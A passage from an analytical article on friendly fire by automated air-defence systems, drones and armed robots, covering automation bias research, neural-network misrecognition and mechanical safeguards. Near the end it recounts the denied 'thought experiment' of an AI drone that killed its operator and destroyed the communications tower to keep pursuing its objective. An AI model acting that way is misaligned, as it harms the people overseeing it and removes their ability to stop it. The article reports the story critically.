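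The false label also created the deadline, because a crew that believes a missile is coming has to fire before it arrives. Without that deadline, the crew could have kept watching the Tornado, and waiting would probably have corrected the label.

Some checks take only seconds if somebody has prepared them. The Tornado was flying as one of a pair, and the other aircraft had a working transponder. The Cove article suggests that a crew who knew this would have been more likely to override the label. But the information had to reach the battery before the engagement began, and the battery had no data link.

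Guided missiles give operators some extra time after launch. A Patriot crew, for example, can abort a missile in flight. After the loss of the F/A-18C, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in charge at the battalion's command post for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and accused the board of hindsight. The board's reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence the officer had. But a few more seconds would have helped him only if he already suspected a mistake, and several screens were showing a ballistic missile.

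A command centre needs more time than a single crew because each person must understand the last one's report before passing it on. By the table's figures, even a competent team would have been too late to stop the Gettysburg's second missile. However, almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the battle watch captain, more than three times the 85 seconds in the example. Slow communication alone is therefore a poor explanation for the delay.

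### Why doubt may never start

An operator may fail to question a false label for at least three reasons.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An operator with this bias might see that the aircraft labelled a drone is as large as a helicopter and is following the usual approach route, and still accept the label. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning. The idea goes back to research in the 1990s. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) quotes a 1996 paper by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, which said people use automated advice as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

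*Loss of vigilance* means that an operator stops paying close attention because nothing has happened for a long time. The operator may then miss the track or need several seconds to understand the situation. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be alert at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

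*Expectation* leads people to see what they expect in unclear information, even when no machine is involved. The crew of the Vincennes expected an attack and reported that a climbing airliner was descending.

A measure against one of these problems can make another worse. An alarm may get an inattentive operator's attention, but an operator with automation bias may accept it too readily. Crews who learn to distrust their computers might question a false Patriot label, but the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to their computer's data.

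More reliable equipment can also make operators less likely to catch its errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. In an illustrative case, a console mislabels 10 of every 100 tracks, and its wary operator catches seven of the errors, leaving three. A better console mislabels one track in 100, but its trusting operator catches only one error in five, leaving 0.8 errors per 100 tracks. The better console is still much safer, but a designer who assumed that the operator would still catch 70 percent of errors would expect only 0.3 per 100 tracks to remain, underestimating the number of uncaught errors by a factor of nearly three.

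### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice when they identify aircraft. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States. The samples were representative of all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants learned to distinguish their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft. They had 10 or 7 seconds for each and saw only part of the picture. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but the advice was right or wrong at random.

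People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most. This suggests a short introduction to AI could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, there is little evidence about real expertise, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The people at the top of the scale had therefore mostly heard about AI and used it, but few had shown that they understood it.

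In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 20 of 516 cases, or 3.9 percent. The survey group did so in 143 of 1,592 cases, or 9.0 percent.

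These percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates after statistical adjustment were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the others. Even these figures include people who had started with the wrong answer and so had no right answer to give up. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the others 52 percent. If each group did as well in the later trials, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up about a tenth of the time when the AI contradicted them, and the others about a third of the time.

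The public's 52 percent is barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. This weakens the comparison but probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the groups, since the cadets still did better when the researchers controlled for practice scores.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was more common than automation bias. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but they seem to have counted nearly every trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier trials each, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which would make about 524 trials with advice, and the published total is 516. If the count included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, then cadets who gave the right answer and kept it were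 recorded as rejecting the AI's advice, and the 45 percent figure is very weak evidence of distrust.

The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The "well-tested" advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets were relying on a reputation. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, and it would have been sensible if the description had been accurate. A Patriot crew who had heard that their system was reliable could also trust it more than its performance justified.

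The experiment differs from air defence in several ways. It took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test vigilance, and its design could not measure errors of omission. The AI was wrong in about half of the trials, and a crew would soon stop trusting a military system that was wrong so often. If Lyell and Coiera are right, cadets might follow a higher share of wrong recommendations from a more reliable system. Serving soldiers may also do worse than cadets, who are taught about AI. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

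In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, but also made less effort when the AI's confidence was high. A crew that claims to be sceptical of its computer may therefore still check less than it would without one.

In that experiment, the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. For a weapon, this would be safe only if the machine's confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. Patriot mistook the Tornado for a missile and still showed its crew a definite missile symbol.

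### From operating to monitoring

Hawley's work for the Army helps explain why Patriot crews were poorly prepared to use their minute. Early versions of the system were only a little more automated than its predecessor, Hawk, and crews controlled most of an engagement themselves. The Army then added automation over 25 years, and the operators became supervisors of a computer. They had less to do but more indications to watch, and they got less practice at the tasks they would have to take over in an emergency. According to Hawley, people in this position are slower to notice a problem and need longer to respond. Crews therefore need part of the minute to work out what is happening before they can question the label.

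The Army Research Laboratory's study of the two shootdowns began in the summer of 2004, after Vane's question about boredom and panic. Hawley and his colleagues read documents from the official investigations, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Crews mostly practiced routine drills, which they could master without having to judge whether the computer was right. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

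The Army had trained crews to perceive, decide and act quickly, but not to doubt the system. Hawley put little blame on the operators because they had done what the Army taught them. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person has to press the button.

This was a case study of two accidents whose outcome everyone knew, and Hawley had a stake in the conclusion because he had warned the Army about the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. But the warning also supports his explanation, since it came 11 years before the shootdowns. A later test is further evidence that the problem went beyond two unlucky crews. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley writes, friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still "all-too-frequent". It is unclear from the test how much of this was due to the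 software, because the crews were also poorly trained.

### The Army's habits and the Navy's

If training and habits matter this much, two services with similar equipment should make different mistakes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines this idea by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis function by function. On both systems, the crew can identify tracks by hand or leave this to the computer. Both can either recommend a target and wait for a person to act, or fire automatically unless a person intervenes. Unlike a Patriot crew, an Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF challenges, automatic identification and the removal of suspected false tracks.

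The Army and the Navy used these functions differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The researchers describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes disaster. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a climbing civilian airliner. That claim is somewhat stronger than the evidence, since investigators found that the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb and a civilian IFF code. Either way, the crew had correct data and misjudged it, so more human authority over the machine would not have helped.

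A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty and called for as many aircraft as possible to investigate a contact that did not answer. But if time was short, the rule was that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who followed this rule could doubt the equipment, as the manual encouraged, and still fire at a friendly aircraft because there was no time to check.

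The comparison between the services is limited because it covers only a few accidents, and because a ship under attack is in a different position from a battery on land. A month after the comparison was published, the Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired at friendly jets. Investigators found that people at every level had relied too much on the ship's equipment, the fault that the comparison associates with the Army. A service's general attitude to automation is evidently a poor guide to what a particular crew on watch will do.

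### Is human control only nominal?

Bode and Watts (2021) go further than Hawley, arguing in *Meaning-less Human Control* that human control over particular targeting decisions has become "meaningless" in some situations. They studied 28 air-defence systems and examined in detail the accidents involving four of them, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. The 28 systems, listed in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021), range from close-in guns such as the AK-630M to ballistic missile interceptors such as THAAD. In their view, the systems work too fast and do too much for operators to think their decisions through, and each new automated function has left people with less to control. They also argue that militaries have come to accept this reduced role as normal without openly deciding to.

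They set three conditions for real control, besides the ability to abort an attack. The table applies these conditions to two shootdowns, with answers inferred from the investigations.

| Condition | Patriot crew, Tornado | Gettysburg watch |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand how the system identifies targets and where it fails | No. The Army had not taught crews about the known misclassifications. | Partly. IFF faults were frequent, but the new watch did not know about the current one. |
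| Operators understand the situation around them | No. The battery had no data link to headquarters. | No. Observers believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. |
| Operators can question the machine's result | Barely. They had about a minute and a slow radio relay. | Yes. Investigators found that there was enough time. |

The Patriot crew's control can fairly be called "nominal", because they had the authority to refuse but almost no basis for refusing. The term fits the Gettysburg less well. Its captain had real control but used it badly, since he had reasons to distrust his equipment and could have waited.

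The study's main weakness is its choice of cases. Accidents can show how human control fails, but not how often. Cases where an operator doubts a label, checks it and holds fire seldom lead to an investigation, so they are largely missing from the public record. The study's 28 descriptions of equipment and handful of disasters are also a narrow basis for a claim about air defence in general. Its authors favour a treaty that would make meaningful human control a legal obligation, though that does not make them wrong.

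Defenders of automation reply that people also attack their own side without it. Washington's men did so in 1758, and fighter pilots are suspected in the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026. A fair test would compare how often friendly fire occurs, per opportunity, with and without automation. Existing counts do not list incidents with automated weapons separately, so nobody can yet say whether automation has raised or lowered the total. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* takes a middle position and places the main danger in how people use and over-rely on machines.

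A stronger reply is that some attacks are too fast for people. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a crew facing many ballistic missiles at once needs a high degree of automation. If each track takes 55 seconds to check and six missiles arrive within a minute, one crew can check only one of them. Hawley warns that operators who trust the system too little are also dangerous in such an attack, because they may keep it from defending them. Bode and Watts's three conditions would probably rule out this kind of defence if they were applied strictly to every shot.

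Before such an attack begins, a commander can still decide when to allow automatic fire and against which kinds of target, taking into account how many friendly aircraft are nearby. This only works if the crew knows which mode the system is in. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18C incident, the officer in charge did not know. Patriot's design also made it hard to correct such a choice later. Hawley describes its automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

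After the F/A-18C was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. The batteries launched no more missiles during the war, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get approval, and Hawley considers it luck that there were no more of them to shoot down.

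## Armed robots and drones that recognise targets with learned software

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria were too broad. Engineers had written those criteria down, so the British inquiry could find the fault by comparing them with how the jet had flown. Some newer weapons instead use a neural network, a program that derives its criteria from examples. A network can cause the same kind of sensing fault, but investigators would have no list of criteria to inspect.

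### How a network learns to recognise a target

Suppose an armed robot guards a road, and its camera software has to sort vehicles into enemy and friendly. Its makers would train the network roughly as follows:

1. People collect thousands of pictures of vehicles and label each one "enemy" or "friendly".
2. The network turns each picture into numbers and combines them using a large set of adjustable values called weights. The result is two scores, one for each label.
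3. A training program compares the scores with the correct label and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.
4. After many rounds, the developers test the network on labelled pictures that they kept out of the training.

The finished network may contain millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "flies faster than 200 metres a second". Engineers can find out which parts of a picture affected a score, but this gives them only clues, so they may not know what the network has learned. If most pictures of friendly vehicles came from a grassy training area, for example, the network may be relying on the grass to recognise them. Test pictures from the same area won't reveal the mistake, which will appear only when a friendly vehicle is somewhere without grass, such as on a snowy road.

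The mistake is also harder to correct. A Patriot crew could apparently have typed narrower criteria into the console, but the robot's makers would have to collect pictures of vehicles in snow, retrain the network and repeat all the tests, because the new weights may cause errors with vehicles that the old ones handled well. Written rules would not necessarily be better, though, because they suit measurements such as speed and altitude but work poorly on camera pictures, in which a lorry may appear at any angle and half hidden by a hedge.

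The robot may also show its operator a confidence figure. Many networks calculate it from the scores with this formula, in which e is about 2.718:

confidence in "enemy" = e^(enemy score) ÷ (e^(enemy score) + e^(friendly score))

The software scores the labels "enemy" and "friendly", then converts the scores into percentages that must add up to 100, however badly both labels fit. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 4 for enemy and 1 for friendly give 95 percent for enemy, and so do scores of −2 and −5. A tractor unlike anything in the training pictures might get two such low scores, and the operator would see the same figure as for an obvious enemy tank. The makers can add an "unknown" label, but they can train it only on the unfamiliar objects they thought to include.

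### Captured vehicles

Now suppose the robot's side has captured some armoured vehicles and uses them, so both sides drive the same type. The only visible difference is a white square painted on the friendly ones. The network detects the square on 90 percent of friendly vehicles in good conditions, but on only 30 percent when they are muddy. It never detects a square on an enemy vehicle. These numbers are invented.

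In the tests, 60 of every 100 vehicles were enemy and 40 were friendly. The network correctly labelled the 60 enemy vehicles but also labelled four friendly ones "enemy" because it missed the square. An "enemy" label was therefore right in 60 of 64 cases, or 94 percent, and the developers set the confidence display to match.

| Conditions | Friendly vehicles per 100 | Labelled "enemy" | Friendly among them | Confidence shown | Actual chance of an enemy |
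|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the tests | 40 | 64 | 4 | 94% | 94% |
| Mud | 40 | 88 | 28 | 94% | 68% |
| Mostly friendly traffic | 90 | 19 | 9 | 94% | 53% |
| Mostly friendly traffic, and mud | 90 | 73 | 63 | 94% | 14% |

The confidence figure doesn't change, because a friendly vehicle with a muddy square looks the same on camera as an enemy vehicle, and a single picture doesn't show how much of the traffic is friendly. An operator who had read the test report would have good reason to trust the figure, but in the worst case would be wrong six times out of seven.

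A written rule that "no white square means enemy" would cause the same mistakes. But a sergeant who knew the rule would also know that it fails when mud covers the square, and could tell crews to wash their vehicles. With a network, even the developers may not know that the result depends on the square.

More varied training pictures reduce this problem but don't remove it. Brookings quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argues that a battlefield always varies more than the data sample used to build a weapon. The enemy can also add variation on purpose, for instance by painting white squares on its own vehicles.

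The defence analyst Larry Lewis, whose argument Brookings also reports, proposes that uncrewed weapons hold fire or move closer until the target is clear, since losing a machine kills no one. A robot could do this while guarding an empty road, but if soldiers were sleeping behind it, waiting would put them at risk.

### Friends on the ground

IFF suits aircraft because each one can carry a transponder and there are few obstacles between it and the radar. An army has far more vehicles, as well as soldiers on foot, and hills and buildings block radio signals between them. A transponder's reply may also help the enemy locate whoever is carrying it. Ground troops therefore depend more on markings, agreed routes and radio messages.

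Most drones at the front in Ukraine carry no identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to Forsal's Polish news report *Ukraiński operator zestrzelił amerykański dron! Potem to jeszcze opublikował*. A drone operator told the journalist Sinéad Baker that both sides' reconnaissance drones use the same radio frequencies, so Ukrainian units sometimes jam their own.

In January 2026 a Ukrainian interceptor drone destroyed a Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone in Ukrainian service. *«Вогонь по своїх»*, published by Новини Донбасу, gives the fullest account, which comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio and electronic warfare. A crew had launched the Switchblade at an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut off its control, and it flew back to a reserve point and circled near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system wrongly marked it as hostile, and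 the interceptor's crew mistook it for a Russian V2U, which looks similar. Forsal adds that somebody published the video as an example of a successful interception.

People decided to fire, relying on a false label. It is unclear whether software or a person assigned the label. The account depends on one specialist, who supplied these details only after his first comments. If he is right, the drone looked more like an enemy because it responded to losing contact by circling over Ukrainian troops, as an attacker searching for a target might.

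Nobody knows how often this happens. UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"* summarises interviews by Business Insider. In it, Mykyta Rozhkov of the drone maker Frontline Robotics calls friendly fire and friendly jamming a main cause of equipment losses at the front. He gives no figures, and his company sells such equipment. Soldiers told Business Insider that they sometimes have to shoot at any drone, jam every frequency, or cut the optical fibre that an operator controls it through. One said that everyone in his unit carried scissors to cut the fibre.

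This may be a sensible policy against small drones, because mistakenly shooting down a friendly one destroys only a machine, but waiting could let an enemy drone kill people. The opposite error may have occurred in January 2024, when an enemy drone killed American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that troops had mistaken it for a US drone returning to base, according to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

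The same readiness to shoot is far more dangerous when crewed aircraft are nearby. UNIAN's *Россия сбила собственный вертолет, который охотился за украинскими дронами*, which relays a Forbes article from July 2026, reports that a Russian team hunting Ukrainian drones with a shoulder-launched missile shot down a Russian Ka-52 helicopter that was hunting the same drones. One of the two crew members died. A person chose the target, and the report doesn't mention any recognition software. Ukrainian media have an interest in publicising Russian blunders, so the details are less certain than the basic event.

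### What a shared map can show

Friendly units that can't answer a radio challenge can report their positions instead, as ships and aircraft do over Link 16. Each vehicle or drone calculates its position from satellite signals and sends it by radio. UNIAN reports that Ukraine's battle-management system, Delta, includes a map layer for tracking and managing Ukrainian drones.

A friendly symbol close to a target is a good reason to hold fire, but the lack of one, like a missing IFF reply, does little to justify shooting. The map also can't distinguish objects that are closer together than its margin of error.

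If the enemy jams the radio link, the last report may stay on the map while the vehicle drives on. If the enemy jams the satellite signals, the receiver can no longer calculate its position and has to leave it blank or estimate it from earlier speed and direction. The enemy can also send counterfeit satellite signals, known as spoofing, from which the receiver calculates a false position. The map then shows a fresh report in the wrong place, and a crew that sees friendly forces marked a kilometre away may feel safe attacking the vehicle in front of it.

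A vehicle can detect some spoofing by comparing its satellite position with the distance its wheels have rolled or with readings from its motion sensors. For example, if a lorry's satellite position jumps two kilometres in a second, that position is false, but a slow drift is harder to notice.

Live position reports might not have saved the Switchblade, because the jamming that cut off its control could have blocked them too. A message sent before take-off would have avoided this common-cause failure. Operators already tell neighbouring units when and in which direction their drones will fly, according to UNIAN. They could also say where a drone will circle if it loses contact.

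### What current weapons decide

Ukraine uses gun turrets with learned software against drones. In May 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced that more than ten units were using one model. The turret detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the attack with one button. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, identifies the maker as UFORCE and the weapon as a 7.62 mm machine gun with a range of up to 800 metres. The turret can recognise ground targets as well as aircraft.

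A person still decides whether to fire, by pressing the button, but has little time to do so. A drone flying at 40 metres a second covers 800 metres in 20 seconds, and the turret uses some of that time to detect and track it. A 30-second radio call, as in the earlier time budget, would take too long. The operator can refuse quickly only if the screen shows something the software has not already used, such as a clear picture or a map of friendly flights. The published descriptions don't include what the screen shows.

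Armed ground robots depend more on their operators. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* describes DevDroid's TW 12.7, a tracked or wheeled robot that carries an M2 Browning heavy machine gun. The unit says it held frontline areas for 45 days with a single robot, which it serviced every two days. A soldier controlled the robot remotely, much as soldiers had controlled SWORDS. DevDroid has acknowledged friendly-fire mistakes involving its robots and called them small accidents. In context, it seems to have meant that Ukrainian troops fired at the robots, rather than that the robots fired at them.

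In a drone with terminal guidance, software takes over for the last part of the attack. The operator typically picks a target on the video, and the software steers towards it even if jamming or a hill then cuts the link. If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the target and flying at 25 metres a second, nobody controls it for the last 20 seconds. In that time the software may lose the target behind smoke and pick up a similar vehicle beside it, and the operator can neither see the new target nor stop the drone.

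Larger aircraft are beginning to find targets themselves. In July 2026 the US Air Force and the manufacturer Anduril tested the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet. According to OECD's *US Air Force Tests AI-Enabled Drone in Live Missile Launch* (2026), it located a simulated threat and launched a real AIM-120 missile under human supervision. A test with a simulated target covers the sequence from detection to launch, but gives little evidence of whether the aircraft could distinguish a real enemy from a friend. The OECD summary, which an AI system wrote, doesn't explain what the supervisor saw or could stop.

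Ukraine's Sea Baby boats can carry a gun turret with automatic aiming, according to Kyiv Independent's *SBU reveals next-gen Sea Baby naval drones*. A general in Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told reporters that the newest boats have "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting" (Euronews, 2025). He may have meant anything from a coloured box on a screen to a system that stops the gun from firing. The SBU has apparently not published test results. People still steer the boats from a control centre in a van, the Daily Observer reported.

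| Weapon | What the machine does | What a person decides | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian anti-drone turret | Finds and tracks drones, calculates their path | Whether to fire | Unpublished |
| TW 12.7 ground robot | Carries out remote commands | Where to drive and aim, and when to fire | Presumably camera video |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Follows the chosen target to impact | Which target to attack | Video, until the link fails |
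| Sea Baby with gun turret | Aims automatically, may help to identify targets | Where to steer; control of firing is unclear | A remote view in the van; details unpublished |

Almost all of this information comes from manufacturers, a ministry, a security service or the unit using the weapon. None of them gives an error rate, and no public investigation appears to have attributed a friendly soldier's death to one of these recognition networks. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence of safety, because armies at war rarely publish such investigations and a drone that destroys itself on impact leaves few records.

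### The drone boats off California

The best-documented recent accidents involve uncrewed US Navy boats in tests, and their causes did not involve target recognition. On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone boat's engine started. The drone boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy's preliminary finding that the drone boat had received an "inadvertent command". The Navy didn't answer when asked whether the command had come from a person or a malfunction.

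Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a longer account, and Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces a passage from it. According to Manson, an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. The boat sped away while still attached to the towboat, then swung from side to side in front of it. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone boat. When it headed towards the man in the water, another captain had to put his own boat between them.

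The 80-metre rule probably explains part of this. A boat on a shorter tow rope can never get far enough away from the towboat, so the software would keep steering it away. The rule does not explain why the boat turned back, and Manson writes that the reason is still unclear.

In both accounts, the boat received a command nobody meant to send. The boat seems to have followed that command, so strictly this was not an actuation fault. People nearby also could not easily see which mode the boat was in. Manson reports that the boats later got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their operating mode.

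Reuters reported a second accident in July 2025. One drone boat stalled during a Navy test, and while officials tried to fix a software problem, another hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A source with direct knowledge attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the autonomy software added to them. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment, but Reuters verified the video. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and told Manson that the operator who made the June mistake was not its employee.

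The Wall Street Journal reported another failed exercise, involving boats that used Anduril's software. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage in which four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Although this was a warning in an internal report rather than an accident, it shows that the people beside the boats considered themselves in danger.

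None of these reports describes a boat firing a weapon. According to Manson, the officials behind the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. The Navy has since used such boats on operations. Defence Blog's *Saronic’s drone boat made history rescuing Apache crew off Oman* cites the manufacturer Saronic as saying that one of its boats rescued two helicopter crew members off Oman in June 2026.

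### A laser and a border drone

In late February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a small US Customs and Border Protection drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026) identifies the weapon as AeroVironment's LOCUST and dates the incident to a Wednesday, while Funk and Toropin (2026) date it to Thursday 26 February. The agencies involved confirmed in a joint statement that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

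The border agency had not told the Pentagon it was flying a drone there, according to DroneXL (2026), which cites officials who spoke to The New York Times. About two weeks earlier, border personnel using a LOCUST on loan from the Army had reportedly shot down a party balloon they mistook for a drug cartel's drone.

None of the accounts attributes either mistake to recognition software or explains what the operators saw. A network that could identify every drone's exact model might not have saved this one, since smugglers can buy many of the models that government agencies use. A shared flight plan would have been more useful. In April the aviation authority and the Pentagon announced that they had put proper protocols in place, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone-Destroying Laser Doesn’t Pose Threat to Planes, FAA Says* (2026). Their published conclusion that the laser posed no undue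 risk to passenger aircraft does not cover the risk of hitting another friendly drone.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

People sometimes blame AI for accidents before anyone knows the cause. Days after the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked the shootdown to the dangers of AI, but acknowledged that the cause might have been software, human error or both. The suspicion that Kuwaiti fighter pilots were responsible further weakens the link.

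The most famous story of this kind describes a simulation that never happened. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. The society's report of his talk described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. When its operator told it to hold off, it killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

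The story spread widely, and the Air Force denied it on 2 June. Its spokesperson Ann Stefanek said, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Navy Times, 2023). According to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said that the thought experiment had come from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run it, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

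The imaginary drone also had a different fault from those described above. It recognised its operator correctly but attacked because its designers had given it a badly chosen objective. The robot on the muddy road would fire on its own side even though its objective was right.

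## Stops, interlocks and hazard analysis for the weapon itself

An armed robot on a muddy road could mistake most friendly vehicles for enemies, and its makers might not learn why until after an accident. But a steel block on its gun mount can keep the barrel from pointing at soldiers sleeping behind the robot, whatever the software has recognised. Such safeguards limit what a weapon can do when something goes wrong, so engineers don't have to predict every fault. They do little against sensing faults, though, because a friendly helicopter mislabelled as an enemy may be inside the arc where the gun is allowed to fire.

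### From empty ground to the emergency stop

The simplest safeguard is distance, because no fault in the gun can hurt anyone if nobody stands where it could hit. Shells from a 35 mm cannon fly for kilometres, so a unit can seldom clear the whole circle, but the layout of the position still matters. Suppose the invented airfield gun swings at 60 degrees a second while firing nine shells a second. The shells leave nearly 7 degrees apart, so the gaps between them are just over 2 metres at a range of 20 metres and 23 metres at 200 metres. The sweep would probably miss a soldier at the longer range. Staggering the guns also helps, because it prevents a single burst from travelling down the whole row, as one did at Lohatla. Distance stops protecting people when they enter the cleared ground, as technicians may do to fix a jammed gun. Clearing the ground may be impossible on an airfield, because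 the people the gun protects are all around it.

An *end-stop* is a steel block on the fixed base that catches a lug on the turning part. It can stop a swing caused by a runaway motor, a reversed wire or recoil, and it needs no power. A hard enough impact will break it. The energy of a turning mount grows with the square of its speed, so a stop built for 60 degrees a second has to absorb four times the energy it was designed for if the mount hits it at 120. The stop may also be missing, as one expert claimed of the gun at Lohatla. An anti-aircraft gun has to turn all the way round in combat, so crews need to be able to remove its stops, and someone has to refit them before the gun fires at ground targets.

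A *power cut-off* at the arc limit is a switch that the mount opens as it turns too far. Unlike a steel block, it can end the firing as well as the turn. However, the mount keeps moving after the power goes off:

stopping angle = speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

If friction slows the airfield gun by 120 degrees a second every second, it coasts another 15 degrees from a speed of 60 degrees a second, and 60 degrees from a speed of 120. The designer therefore has to put the switch well inside the danger line. The switch fails if its contacts weld together, or if a technician forgets to remove a wire used to bridge it during a repair. It also can't stop a swing driven by recoil, or stop a gun from firing when its worn sear no longer catches the bolt.

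A *brake that engages on power loss* shortens the coasting. Springs press its pads against a disc, and an electromagnet holds them off as long as current flows, so a severed cable applies the brake. Such a brake would probably have held the SWORDS robot on its slope when the motor switched off. Oil on the pads can make it slip. A brake on the motor's shaft can't hold the barrels if the clutch has disconnected the motor from the mount, so a brake on the turntable is safer. However, an enemy can lock the gun by cutting one cable.

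*Separate arm and fire circuits* prevent a single stray signal from firing an idle gun. The arming circuit connects the power, and the firing circuit releases the bolt. If each circuit receives a stray signal on one day in 10,000, and the two are independent, both will receive one on the same day once in 100 million days. The advantage disappears if both wires run through one connector and water gets into it. The circuits also offer no protection while the gunner is firing at a proper target, since both are then active. Nor can they prevent a very hot barrel from setting off a round.

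In a *software no-fire zone*, the computer compares the barrel's bearing with a stored list of forbidden directions and blocks any command to fire there. It can protect a complicated area, such as a refuelling point and two roads, while still letting the gun turn past it. But it depends on an accurate bearing. If the crew sets the gun up with its north reference 5 degrees out, the edge of the zone is about 17 metres out of place at 200 metres. A short circuit between the computer and the gun bypasses the zone.

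An *emergency stop* can interrupt faults that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button. In the earlier time budget, even a gunner who watched the barrel throughout barely had time to do this. The button has to cut power to the motors and the firing circuit directly. On a remote-controlled weapon, it may instead send a "stop" message through the same radio link and computer that have just failed. The button also has to be within reach of the person who can see the danger. When the Navy's drone boat capsized its towboat off California, the towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone boat.

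### What one stop is worth

Engineers can estimate the value of a stop with a fault tree, which starts from an accident and works back to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of causes that must all occur, and add the probabilities of causes that are each enough on their own. Adding is accurate if the probabilities are all small.

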